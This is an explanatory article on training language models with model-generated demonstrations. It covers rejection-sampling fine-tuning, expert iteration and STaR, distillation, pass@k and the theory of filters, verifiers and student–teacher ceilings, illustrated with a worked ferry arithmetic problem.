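# Model-generated demonstrations: expert iteration, self-taught reasoning and distillation

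## Demonstrations, their authors and three meanings of a ceiling

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a full response that a language model learns to imitate. The prompt might be a sum, a legal question or a request for a poem. The demonstrator is the person or model that wrote the response. When companies first turned language models into assistants, they hired people to write the responses. Models now write most of them. Developers either have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the attempts that pass a check, or train one model on another's solutions.

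A model that imitates people would presumably get no better than those people. Training on examples written by models might carry a model past its demonstrator. Or it may only replace the old limit with a new one, set by the model's own earlier ability, the check on its examples, or the model it copies. The main families of method are expert iteration, self-taught reasoning and distillation, and people who argue about them often mean different things by a limit.

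### How a model imitates

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the demonstrations. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y_1 to y_T, training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), with the sum running over t = 1, …, T

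where π(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model gives to token t after the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss and a token with 10% adds 2.30, so the largest contributions come from places where the demonstrator wrote something improbable under the model. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the same loss serves for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast body of general text. The differences are practical. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than to write them, and the learning rate is typically 10 to 100 times smaller.

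The formula has no term for whether the response is correct. A demonstration with an arithmetic error trains the model in the same way as a correct one, which is why the demonstration's author matters so much.

People wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data and fine-tuned the GPT-3 model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

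### Where human authors run out

Cost is part of the problem with having people write demonstrations. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged it infeasible to have people write out reasoning for every interesting problem. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that expert labour remains scarce while large datasets grow more expensive. The datasets have also become too large for any plausible team of people to write. According to Lambert, Alpaca, a popular model-written dataset from 2023, held on the order of 10 million training tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, held about 10 billion.

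The other difficulty, which more money would not fix, is that people can demonstrate only what they can do. If no available expert can solve a problem, nobody can write the response, and training on an expert's failed attempt would teach the model to repeat the failure. Even when the expert succeeds, the model learns the expert's method, which may be a poor one for a machine. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that human examples cap a model's performance for this reason. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether for one model, R1-Zero, based on what it called a hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning limit exploration.

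Lambert reports that model-written responses have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. So people still write responses to some of the problems where models are weakest, though few people are competent to do so.

Checking is often easier than writing, which offers a way out. Someone who could never find a proof can run a program that checks one. Every method that follows needs a filter, a rule for deciding which generated responses become demonstrations, even if the rule is to accept them all. A verifier is a filter that tests correctness, such as an answer key, a proof checker, or a set of unit tests, which run code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Many filters are weaker than this. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes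 a language-model critic that rejects reasoning for incoherence, repetition or poor grounding in the image. Such a critic can accept reasoning that is fluent but wrong.

### Three replacements for the human author

The simplest replacement for a human author is the model itself. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model produces many responses to each prompt, a filter discards the bad ones, and supervised fine-tuning uses the rest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They threw out solutions with a wrong answer or a miscalculated equation, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and trained the pretrained model on these together with the original human solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, an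 average of 53 solutions in 100 were correct but only about 5 were distinct, so most correct solutions repeated the equations of another. The filter also doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound. A solution can reach the right number by a bad argument, and the method assumes this happens rarely enough not to matter.

Repeating the procedure is called expert iteration, a name that dates from 2017 work on games. The improved model generates the next batch of samples, and the filter runs again. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner of Zelikman and colleagues, is one example. The model may solve a problem in one round after failing every attempt at it in the round before, and that success then becomes a demonstration. The loop stalls when the model solves no new problems, because the filter passes only successes and failed attempts add no training data. STaR starts each round of training from the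 original pretrained model, while the variant that Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) study in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* continues from the current one.

In distillation, a student model trains on responses generated by a second model, the teacher, which is usually stronger. For reasoning tasks, the valuable part of a response is the reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps before the answer. In the simplest version, the loss is the one above, with the teacher's text as y. One weakness is that the student trains only on the teacher's text, never on its own partial responses that contain mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the responses and the teacher score them. Lambert gives a common form of the score for each token as log π_teacher − log π_student, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than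 the student does. On-policy distillation often requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

An invented problem illustrates what each method would show the model. A ferry has room for 18 cars. It makes 6 full crossings in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, and each afternoon crossing leaves 5 spaces empty. How many cars does it carry that day? The answer key lists 160. Suppose the base model, meaning the model before the training under study, makes ten attempts. One succeeds and nine fail, most of them because they subtract the 5 spaces once instead of four times and get 175.

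| Author of the response | Response on which the model trains |
|---|---|
| A person | Morning: 6 × 18 = 108. Afternoon: 4 × 13 = 52. Total: 160. |
| The model, first round | There are 18 cars on 6 crossings, so 108. In the afternoon 5 spaces are empty, so 13 cars, and 13 × 4 = 52. 108 + 52 = 160. The answer is 160. |
| The model, second round | 10 crossings with 18 cars would make 180. 4 of them had 5 spaces empty, which is 20 cars fewer. 180 − 20 = 160. The answer is 160. |
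| A teacher | Full crossings first: 6 × 18 = 108. The other 4 carry 18 − 5 = 13 each, so 52, and 108 + 52 = 160. Check another way: 10 full crossings carry 180, the empty spaces come to 4 × 5 = 20, and 180 − 20 = 160. The answer is 160. |

The prompt and the loss are the same in every row, but the responses differ. The base model wrote the first-round response unaided, whereas the teacher often checks its answer by a second method, a step the student may almost never write.

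### Counting what a model can already do

The base model usually fails the ferry problem on one attempt, but it solved it when given ten, so whether it can solve the problem depends on the number of tries. Pass@k specifies that number. It is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure Codex, an early programming model, which solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On one of the problems printed in the paper, a single sample had only a 0.005 probability of passing the tests. With a hundred independent samples, the chance of at least one success is about 39%.

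Taking exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives the benchmark score. For the ferry, n = 10 and c = 1. With k = 1 the fraction is 9/10, so pass@1 is 10%. With k = 5 it is C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 126/252, so pass@5 is 50%. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5, which gives 41%, but that estimator is biased and on average comes out too low.

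*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt and that n is reasonably large relative to k. Ten samples can illustrate the formula but are too few for a measurement. The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single try and 0.8 was best for a hundred, since extra tries help only if they vary.

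At large k, pass@k estimates a model's coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to correct responses. Coverage differs from usable skill because pass@100 scores a model on the best of 100 responses, and a user with a real question has no answer key to identify that response. Training that turns a one-in-ten success into a dependable one helps that user a good deal, even if coverage doesn't change.

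### Three ceilings

Most people use "ceiling" to mean the skill of the human demonstrator. To show that a model has passed it, one would need the model to outscore the people who wrote its demonstrations on new problems under comparable conditions. Published comparisons are often looser. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. This put it far above the average contestant, but a company would hire an expert to write solutions. Another mistake is to treat the score of a model trained on human data as a measure of the humans' own skill. The 7-billion-parameter model of Yuan and colleagues scored 35.9% after training on human-written solutions and 41.7% when its own filtered solutions were added. It beat human-only training but was presumably still well below anyone who could write the human solutions.

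The base model's coverage is another kind of ceiling, and it applies even when no human or teacher is involved. Evidence that a trained model has passed it would be a set of problems that the base model fails over very many samples, at a well-chosen temperature, and that the trained model solves regularly with sound reasoning. The reasoning has to be sound because a model can reach a short numerical answer by luck. On a plot of pass@k against k, the trained model's curve would stay above the base model's as k grows. This evidence is always a matter of degree, since a problem that the base model solves once in a hundred tries still has about an 8% chance of producing no success in 256 samples.

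A student has surpassed its teacher's skill only if it outscores the teacher on new problems when both have the same number of attempts, length limit and tools. The comparison should also include the student's score before training, since a student with a better base model may already have been ahead on some tasks.

These ceilings differ in practice, so an unqualified claim that a method "breaks the ceiling" could be true of one and false of the other two. A student that copies traces may learn to solve problems far outside its old coverage and still remain well below its teacher. A model that trains only on its own filtered samples could overtake the experts without leaving its base model's coverage, because the base model learned from the writing of far more people than any company could employ.

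### How reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs prompts and a verifier but no written response to copy. The model produces several responses to each prompt, the verifier marks them, and the update raises the probability of accepted responses and lowers that of rejected ones. In GRPO, the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, each response i in a group receives an advantage

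A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the update pushes its tokens up or down accordingly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ten ferry attempts have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct attempt gets +3 and each of the nine failures gets −0.33. Rejection sampling would train on the one success and ignore the rest.

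Imitating filtered samples is closer to reinforcement learning than it may seem. Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates a reinforcement-learning update in which wrong responses have a weight of zero. GRPO learns from wrong attempts only if the same group also contains a correct one. If every attempt is wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) notes, the group contributes nothing. According to Lambert, many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

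How much the failures add depends on what one measures. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and compared average accuracy on three benchmarks. Training on correct samples alone reached 52.3%, against 56.3% for GRPO, but two technical refinements raised it to 56.1%, so failures added little by this measure. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used the same base model and measured pass@k up to k = 256. Training on successes alone improved pass@1 but fell below the base model once k passed 8, while training on failures alone matched or beat the base model throughout. Repeatedly rewarding the same successes had narrowed the range of what the model would try. Xiong and colleagues saw a related narrowing in their success-only training, which learned faster at first but lost variety and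 was later overtaken by GRPO.

Developers often use both methods in turn. After a long stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI sampled responses from the resulting model, filtered them, and used them in a supervised fine-tuning set that Lambert puts at roughly 800,000 demonstrations.

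## Theory: what filtering and imitation can add

Filtering-based methods are simple enough to derive mathematically how a round of training changes a model's probabilities. The possible changes are quite restricted for a single problem, but much less so for a network that learns from many problems at once.

### The filtered distribution

Write π(y | x) for the probability of a whole response y, and 1[y correct] for a number that is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the filter makes no mistakes, the responses that survive it follow the distribution

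q(y | x) = π(y | x) · 1[y correct] / α(x)

where α(x) is the model's success rate on the problem, the total probability of its correct responses. Dividing by α(x) makes the surviving probabilities add up to one. As Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, fine-tuning on unlimited filtered samples takes a sufficiently flexible model exactly to q.

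Take the ferry problem again, and suppose the base model has two ways of reaching 160.

| Reasoning trace | Before | After exact filtering and fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the morning's cars to the afternoon's (correct) | 9% | 90% |
| Subtracts the 20 empty spaces from 180 (correct) | 1% | 10% |
| All wrong traces together | 90% | 0% |

Accuracy rises from 10% to 100% because the filter multiplies the probability of each correct trace by ten. A trace that had zero probability before filtering still has zero probability, so the model can't produce any trace that it couldn't produce before.

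With a small batch the result is worse. A batch of ten samples contains the rare trace only about 10% of the time. In 56% of batches the common trace is the only correct one, and a model that fits such a batch closely will lose the rare trace. In another 35% all ten attempts fail and the problem contributes nothing. So small samples are enough to cause the narrowing that Zhu and colleagues measured in success-only training, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

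### Why fitting it resembles reinforcement learning

The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise is expected correctness, J = Σ π(y | x) · 1[y correct], summed over all responses. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · 1[y correct] · ∇log π(y | x) = α(x) · E_q[∇log π(y | x)]

where E_q is an average over the filtered distribution. That average is the direction in which fine-tuning on filtered samples moves the model. On one problem, then, the first step of fine-tuning points the same way as the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. The factor α(x) matters when there are many problems. If every success becomes a demonstration, easy problems supply more of them and the factor takes care of itself. A developer who keeps the same number of solutions per problem gives hard problems more weight than the policy gradient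 would.

The match is exact only at the start, because the samples come from the old model and the new one soon differs from it. STaR departs further because Zelikman and colleagues took many steps on each batch and drew one greedy attempt per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves a weaker result that still holds once the models differ. Let u be the new model's probability for a response divided by the old model's. The new model's accuracy is the average of u · 1[y correect] over the old model's samples, and u is always at least 1 + log u. Replacing u with 1 + log u gives the fine-tuning objective plus a constant, so fine-tuning raises a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is exact when the two models agree and loosens as they diverge, which is a reason to draw fresh samples.

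*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that dropping wrong responses keeps training stable. The log-probability of a correct response can't rise above zero, so the objective has a maximum, whereas the log-probability of a wrong response can keep falling without limit.

Repeated rounds have a reading of their own. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, treat them as expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting the model to the estimate. Here the hidden thing is which responses a successful model would give. For any distribution q over correct responses,

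log α(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ π)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from q and is zero when they coincide. Sampling and filtering is the expectation step, and it picks the q that turns the inequality into an equality. Fine-tuning is the maximization step, and it reduces the divergence. If both steps are exact, the average of log α over the training problems can't fall from one round to the next.

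That rules out a decline but guarantees little more. With a perfect filter and an exact fit, the first round already reaches q, so there is nothing left to remove in the second. Liu and colleagues note that in practice, however, gains build up over several rounds. Any gains from later rounds must come from things the idealised picture leaves out, such as small samples, imperfect filters and the effect of one problem on another.

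### Can self-training create information?

Suppose a model solves one problem on 1% of attempts and never solves another. With 64 samples, it has about a 47% chance of solving the first at least once. Its chance of solving the second is 0% however many samples it draws.

A success rate of exactly zero is probably rare. Liu and colleagues assume a non-zero rate on every question, reasoning that a language model can give some probability to any reasonable text. But if the rate is one in a million, it takes about 690,000 samples to have an even chance of at least one success, so in practice which questions a model can learn from depends on the sampling budget.

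A more general objection rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A model that trains on its own outputs is only processing information it already has. An answer key avoids this problem because each verdict adds a fact from outside the model, but a model that judges its own work gets no such information.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, concede that self-training creates no information and argue that the gain is computational. A model may assign a high probability to a good response and still have trouble producing it. Suppose a model begins its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, and after B it has one continuation with a probability of 90%. The likeliest complete response begins with B and has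 a probability of 36%, against 6% for each response that begins with A. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses this response. Finding the likeliest complete response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known fast method always works, but computing the probability of a given response is easy.

Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts probability towards the responses that the model itself scores highest. In their theorems, the score is the base model's log-probability for the whole response. The fine-tuning version samples many responses to each prompt and trains the model on the most likely one.

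The theorems concern whether a model reaches its most likely response. That this response is good is a separate assumption. It would probably be false for the ferry problem, where most of the base model's attempts give the wrong answer, 175, so sharpening would make the model reliably wrong. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, choosing the most likely of 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding only for some. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples rose, in part because short responses have higher probabilities and leave little room for reasoning.

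How much sampling this takes depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues define for this purpose as

C = E_x[1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)]

where y*(x) is the likeliest response to prompt x and the average runs over prompts. If every y* has a probability of 1%, C is 100. The worst prompts dominate the average: if y* has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.01% on the other half, C is about 5,000. Any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the likeliest samples comes close to this minimum, so a cleverer way of using the same passive samples wouldn't improve much on it in the worst case.

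Exploration can avoid the requirement. Huang and colleagues analyse a reinforcement-learning method with a bonus for trying responses that the model would otherwise neglect. The number of samples it needs depends on how much evidence about some responses reveals about others, given the type of model, rather than on C. For a simple class of models with d parameters, this number grows as a power of d, while the number needed by the fine-tuning method can grow exponentially. The result also requires the most likely response to be more probable than the second most likely by a fixed margin, and Huang and colleagues describe the example as stylised. Even if the result carries over to large networks, exploration only reduces the number of samples needed to reach the same endpoint, the base model's own most likely response.

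### The gap between generating and verifying

If a model is to improve by its own judgement, it has to be better at recognising good responses than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a number. For a generator f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is accuracy. With an answer key, the ferry problem has a gap of 90 percentage points. A verifier that accepts at random has a gap of zero. If ε is the accuracy lost when the retrained model fails to match the filtered distribution, a round of training gains at least gap − ε.

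Song and colleagues measured the gap by having base models score their own responses. On trivia questions, it was under one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, including the 72-billion-parameter one, which answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact presumably doesn't recognise it either. A particular model may also be unable to check answers when checking is easy in principle. On small sudoku puzzles, where anyone who knows the rules can check a grid more easily than fill one, only the largest models benefited. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version had no gap.

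The gap also tends to close. It was larger with stronger verifiers and smaller with stronger generators, whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot. On GSM8K it almost vanished within two or three rounds of self-training, and pass@k fell at large k over those rounds. Two models gained more in the first round than their gap allowed, and Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning to put the answer in the expected format rather than to the verifier's judgement.

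### What a faulty filter lets through

Suppose a filter accepts every correct response and also 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 attempts at the ferry problem, 10 are correct and 90 wrong, so the filter keeps 10 correct responses and 18 wrong ones. Only about 36% of the training data is correct. In general, if the filter accepts a fraction e of wrong responses, the correct share of what it keeps is

α / (α + (1 − α) · e)

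*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for the share of kept data that is wrong and proves that this share rises as the model's ability falls. With the same filter, 83% of the kept data is correct when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 5% is correct when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The filter's output is therefore worst on the hardest problems, where developers most need demonstrations.

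The effect of later rounds depends on whether the filter's mistakes are random or repeated. If each wrong response has an independent 20% chance of passing in each round, exact fitting raises the share of correct responses from 36% to 74% and then 93%. But many filters always give the same response the same verdict, so the wrong responses that passed once will pass again and accuracy stays at 36%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes such a loop as a selection process that removes the errors a verifier can detect and retains the others.

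A filter that accepts nearly all correct responses may still be of little use if it also accepts many wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two language models as verifiers for training an 8-billion-parameter model to program. The smaller verifier recognised slightly more of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs it accepted were wrong, and it gave poorer training rewards. Each verifier was used in only one run, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from accepting wrong programs.

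Filtering by final answer, even with a perfect answer key, lets through wrong reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a toy problem that has two steps, each with two options, in which two mistakes cancel out. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, it reaches the correct answer 52% of the time, and 31% of the accepted traces contain two wrong steps. Three rounds of training on the accepted traces raise the accuracy of each step to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The share of accepted traces with two wrong steps falls from 31% in the first round to 16% in the second and 4% in the third.

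The bad traces fade because the toy model learns each step separately. It sees only the current state, so it can't memorise that a particular pair of mistakes cancels out. Correct steps combine into a correct answer more often than mistakes do, so training favours them. Chang and colleagues prove the same result for any number of steps, provided the base model beats random guessing at every step or all but one. If two steps start at chance, a correct answer gives no evidence about whether either was right, and the model never improves at them. GPT-2 and two other small models roughly followed the predicted curves, although Chang and colleagues had to restrict what the models could see to fit the theory.

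### Why a limit on one problem is not a limit on the network

The filtered distribution is defined separately for each problem, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on a problem the model has solved also changes its probabilities on problems it hasn't.

A model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves a six-step problem once in a million attempts. It solves a two-step problem with the same kind of steps 1% of the time, so 64 samples have a 47% chance of yielding a demonstration. If training on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 80%, the success rate on the six-step problem becomes 26%, even though filtering the model's earlier attempts at that problem would have produced no demonstrations. STaR's success in learning to add long numbers, which its base model could hardly ever do, fits this pattern.

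The argument only works if easier problems exercise every part of the hard one. If one of the six steps needs an idea that comes up nowhere else and that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts, the model will still almost never solve the problem, however much it improves at the other five. Self-training also doesn't guarantee that gains on easier problems will transfer to harder ones. Song and colleagues thought it conceivable that learning simpler tasks would help with harder ones, but in their experiments the only gain beyond the gap came from formatting.

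In 2026 several groups worked out when a progression from easy to hard succeeds. Liu and colleagues start from the fact that a better model gets more of its samples accepted, and so has more data for the next round. If x is the current accuracy, then with high probability the next round's accuracy is at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − k/√x

apart from a small correction. Here γ is the largest share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and k shrinks as the number of questions per round grows. With γ = 0.05 and k = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, a model that starts at 10% has a guaranteed accuracy of 32% after one round, 60% after two and 69% after three, and the guarantee levels off at about 71%. A model that starts at 4% gets no guarantee at all. More questions lower the starting accuracy that the theorem requires and raise the final level.

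Their experiments broadly agree. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7% after three rounds with 2,400 questions each, but fell to 23.5% with 600 questions per round. A model that began at 3% made no lasting progress, and one that began at 98% on an easy set of math problems got slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues then compare a curriculum that moves from easy to hard problems with a fixed mixture of both. The curriculum has a higher guaranteed lower bound on accuracy when neighbouring levels differ moderately in difficulty and each round has enough questions. A higher bound doesn't prove higher accuracy, and the effect varied a good deal in their mathematics tests. A strongly staged curriculum beat the mixture by 17 points on long chains of addition and subtraction, while a fully staged one lost by nearly 7 on rounding roots to the nearest integer. The theory also assumes that only a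 small share of questions have success rates far below the average. This nearly excludes the case of most interest, in which the model almost never solves a large set of problems.

An explicit schedule may be unnecessary. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse reinforcement learning on many-step tasks with problems of mixed difficulty. Easier problems become learnable first, and progress on them makes slightly harder ones learnable. Progress is continuous if difficulty rises smoothly, but a jump in difficulty causes a long plateau before progress resumes.

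In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the model's own performance to choose training problems. They prove that supervised fine-tuning then needs exponentially fewer demonstrations, because the teacher writes responses only where the model struggles. For reinforcement learning, a weak base model requires extra training at the start, but the amount hardly depends on the target accuracy. Coverage still matters, but mainly in this initial stage.

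The easier problems needn't exist beforehand. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the learner breaks a long problem into short ones, trains on those and composes the results. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a more practical version that reformulates problems a model can't solve and adjusts their difficulty as the model improves.

### When a student can exceed its teacher

In distillation the teacher's distribution takes the place of the filtered one. Averaged over unlimited responses from a teacher T, the supervised fine-tuning loss of a student S is

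H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

where H(T), the randomness in the teacher's own responses, doesn't depend on the student. The loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, and at that point the student is a copy of the teacher. This includes the mistakes. A teacher that answers 175 to the ferry problem one time in four will produce a student that does the same.

Filtering changes what the student learns to imitate. If, before training, a perfect answer key removes the responses that answer 175, the student converges on the teacher's correct responses and, unlike the teacher, always gets the ferry problem right. The improvement comes from the filter, as it does when a model trains on its own samples.

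Even without a filter, a student can beat its teacher if something prevents it from copying the teacher exactly. Theorists began looking for the reasons after experiments in which strong models outscored the weak models that had labelled their data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) begins with ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its training data. If the true coefficients have a mean square of 1 and the teacher's estimates add independent noise of the same size, the teacher's mean squared error per coefficient is 1. A student whose penalty halves every coefficient it learns from the teacher has an error of 0.5, with 0.25 from shrinking the true coefficients and 0.25 from the remaining noise.

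This works only once, because if the teacher had already halved its estimates, shrinking them further would remove more signal than noise. Moniri and Hassani prove that under an ordinary ridge penalty, a student can't beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value. With no penalty and ample data, the student recovers the teacher. But a student can beat even a well-tuned teacher if its penalty is better suited to the task, shrinking unimportant coefficients more than important ones.

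Later work on random-feature models, a simplified type of neural network, finds that the advantage can grow with scale. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that a suitably penalised student's error can follow a better scaling law than its teacher's. Stopping the student's training early can have a similar effect. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student learns the main pattern in the teacher's labels before it learns the errors that come from the teacher's random features, so training can be stopped between the two. But if the teacher can't represent part of the true pattern, no stopping time yields more than a constant-factor improvement, because the student can't learn that part from the teacher's labels.

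Language models show some of the same behaviour. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with students learning from the teacher's probabilities for every token. Some students predicted real text better than their teachers did. Beyond a certain point, though, a stronger teacher produced a worse student because its predictions were too hard for the student to match. With enough data or compute, distillation never achieved a lower loss than ordinary training on real text.

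A student can outperform its teacher by using knowledge from its own pretraining that the teacher's labels lack. Moniri and Hassani prove this for a task with an easy component specific to the task and a hard component common to many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy component. A student that acquired the hard component in pretraining learns the easy one from the teacher, retains the hard one and outperforms the teacher. The proof covers two-layer networks after a single training step, a much simpler setting than a language model. Still, this is probably the proven mechanism closest to what happens when a large model learns from a small one.

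## Experiments in which a model trains on its own correct solutions

In early 2022, developers usually got a language model to write out its reasoning in one of two ways. They fine-tuned it on thousands of human-written traces, which was expensive, or put a few worked examples in the prompt, which was cheap but tended to give worse results than fine-tuning on a large set of answers without reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues showed that a few worked examples were enough to start a loop in which the model wrote the rest of the traces itself. Later experiments changed most parts of this loop, and by 2026 much of the debate was about how long its gains last.

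### The Self-Taught Reasoner

A round of STaR goes as follows:

1. The prompt contains about ten questions with reasoning traces and answers, and then a question from the training set. The model continues the pattern with a trace and an answer of its own. Researchers call this few-shot prompting.
2. If the answer matches the key, the trace becomes a demonstration.
3. If it doesn't, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. A new trace that reaches this answer also becomes a demonstration, but without the hint, as if the model had worked unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
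4. The original pretrained model trains on all the demonstrations. Going back to the original each time is a precaution against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning something general.
5. The newly trained model attempts every question again, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Rationalization produces demonstrations for problems the model fails to solve. With the answer 160 in its prompt, a model can work backwards to a solution of the ferry problem that it would rarely find on its own. But it can also write a bad argument that passes the filter because it ends in 160.

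Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop, called STaR, on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life on which people score 89%. GPT-J scored 36.6% with few-shot prompting, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. A GPT-3 model 30 times larger, also fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0%.

Some of this gain depended on including worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts. When they were left out, STaR's accuracy without rationalization fell from 68.8% to 60.9%, hardly better than training on bare answers. With rationalization, it fell less, from 72.5% to 69.9%. The figures are the best that each run achieved on the benchmark's development questions, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

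Multiple-choice questions make a poor filter because a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word associations get about 30%. Some accepted traces only asserted that the correct option had the property in the question. Even so, crowdworkers who ranked traces for the same questions were 30% more likely to prefer STaR's to those from few-shot prompting, and 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to human-written ones. The human-written traces came from an earlier crowdsourcing project, and Zelikman and colleagues thought the preference over them reflected how hard it is to get good explanations that way. They did not conclude that GPT-J reasoned as well as people.

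On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR reached 10.7% accuracy, against 5.8% for training on answers without reasoning. This took more than 36 rounds, and the final training set covered only 28.7% of the problems. Rationalization supplied just 0.5%, so the hint helped little on these problems. GSM8K includes human solutions, but STaR was compared with training on answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether a model learns more from its own traces than from human ones.

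### Addition, one digit at a time

The loop's progress is clearest in addition. GPT-J wrote out each sum column by column from the right, noting every carry. At the start it added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and longer numbers almost never. After 16 rounds it was right on 89.5% of sums of numbers with one to five digits. A GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%.

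Without rationalization, the model stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Every column needs the same operation, so practice on short sums carried over to longer ones. With rationalization, the model learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after one round. In another experiment, the researchers added longer sums around the twentieth round. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had never trained on those lengths. Training also became less stable, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

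This is a large improvement on the base model's usual performance, but people supplied the method. The prompt included ten worked examples for each length that showed the whole procedure, and GPT-J learned through training to carry it out reliably.

The loop also needs a model that can solve some of the problems at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues warn of the opposite problem with yes-or-no questions, where a model reaches the correct answer by chance so often that bad traces overwhelm the good ones.

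An alternative to giving hints is to sample more attempts at a higher temperature. The researchers tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse than STaR without rationalization. More random sampling produced more traces that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. The written steps also drifted into nonsense, and the model stopped improving.

### Many samples per problem

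In 2023, Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and got good results, probably because their method differed from STaR in two ways. Their models had already trained on human solutions to GSM8K, so they started with a much higher success rate, and their filter also rejected solutions with miscalculated equations.

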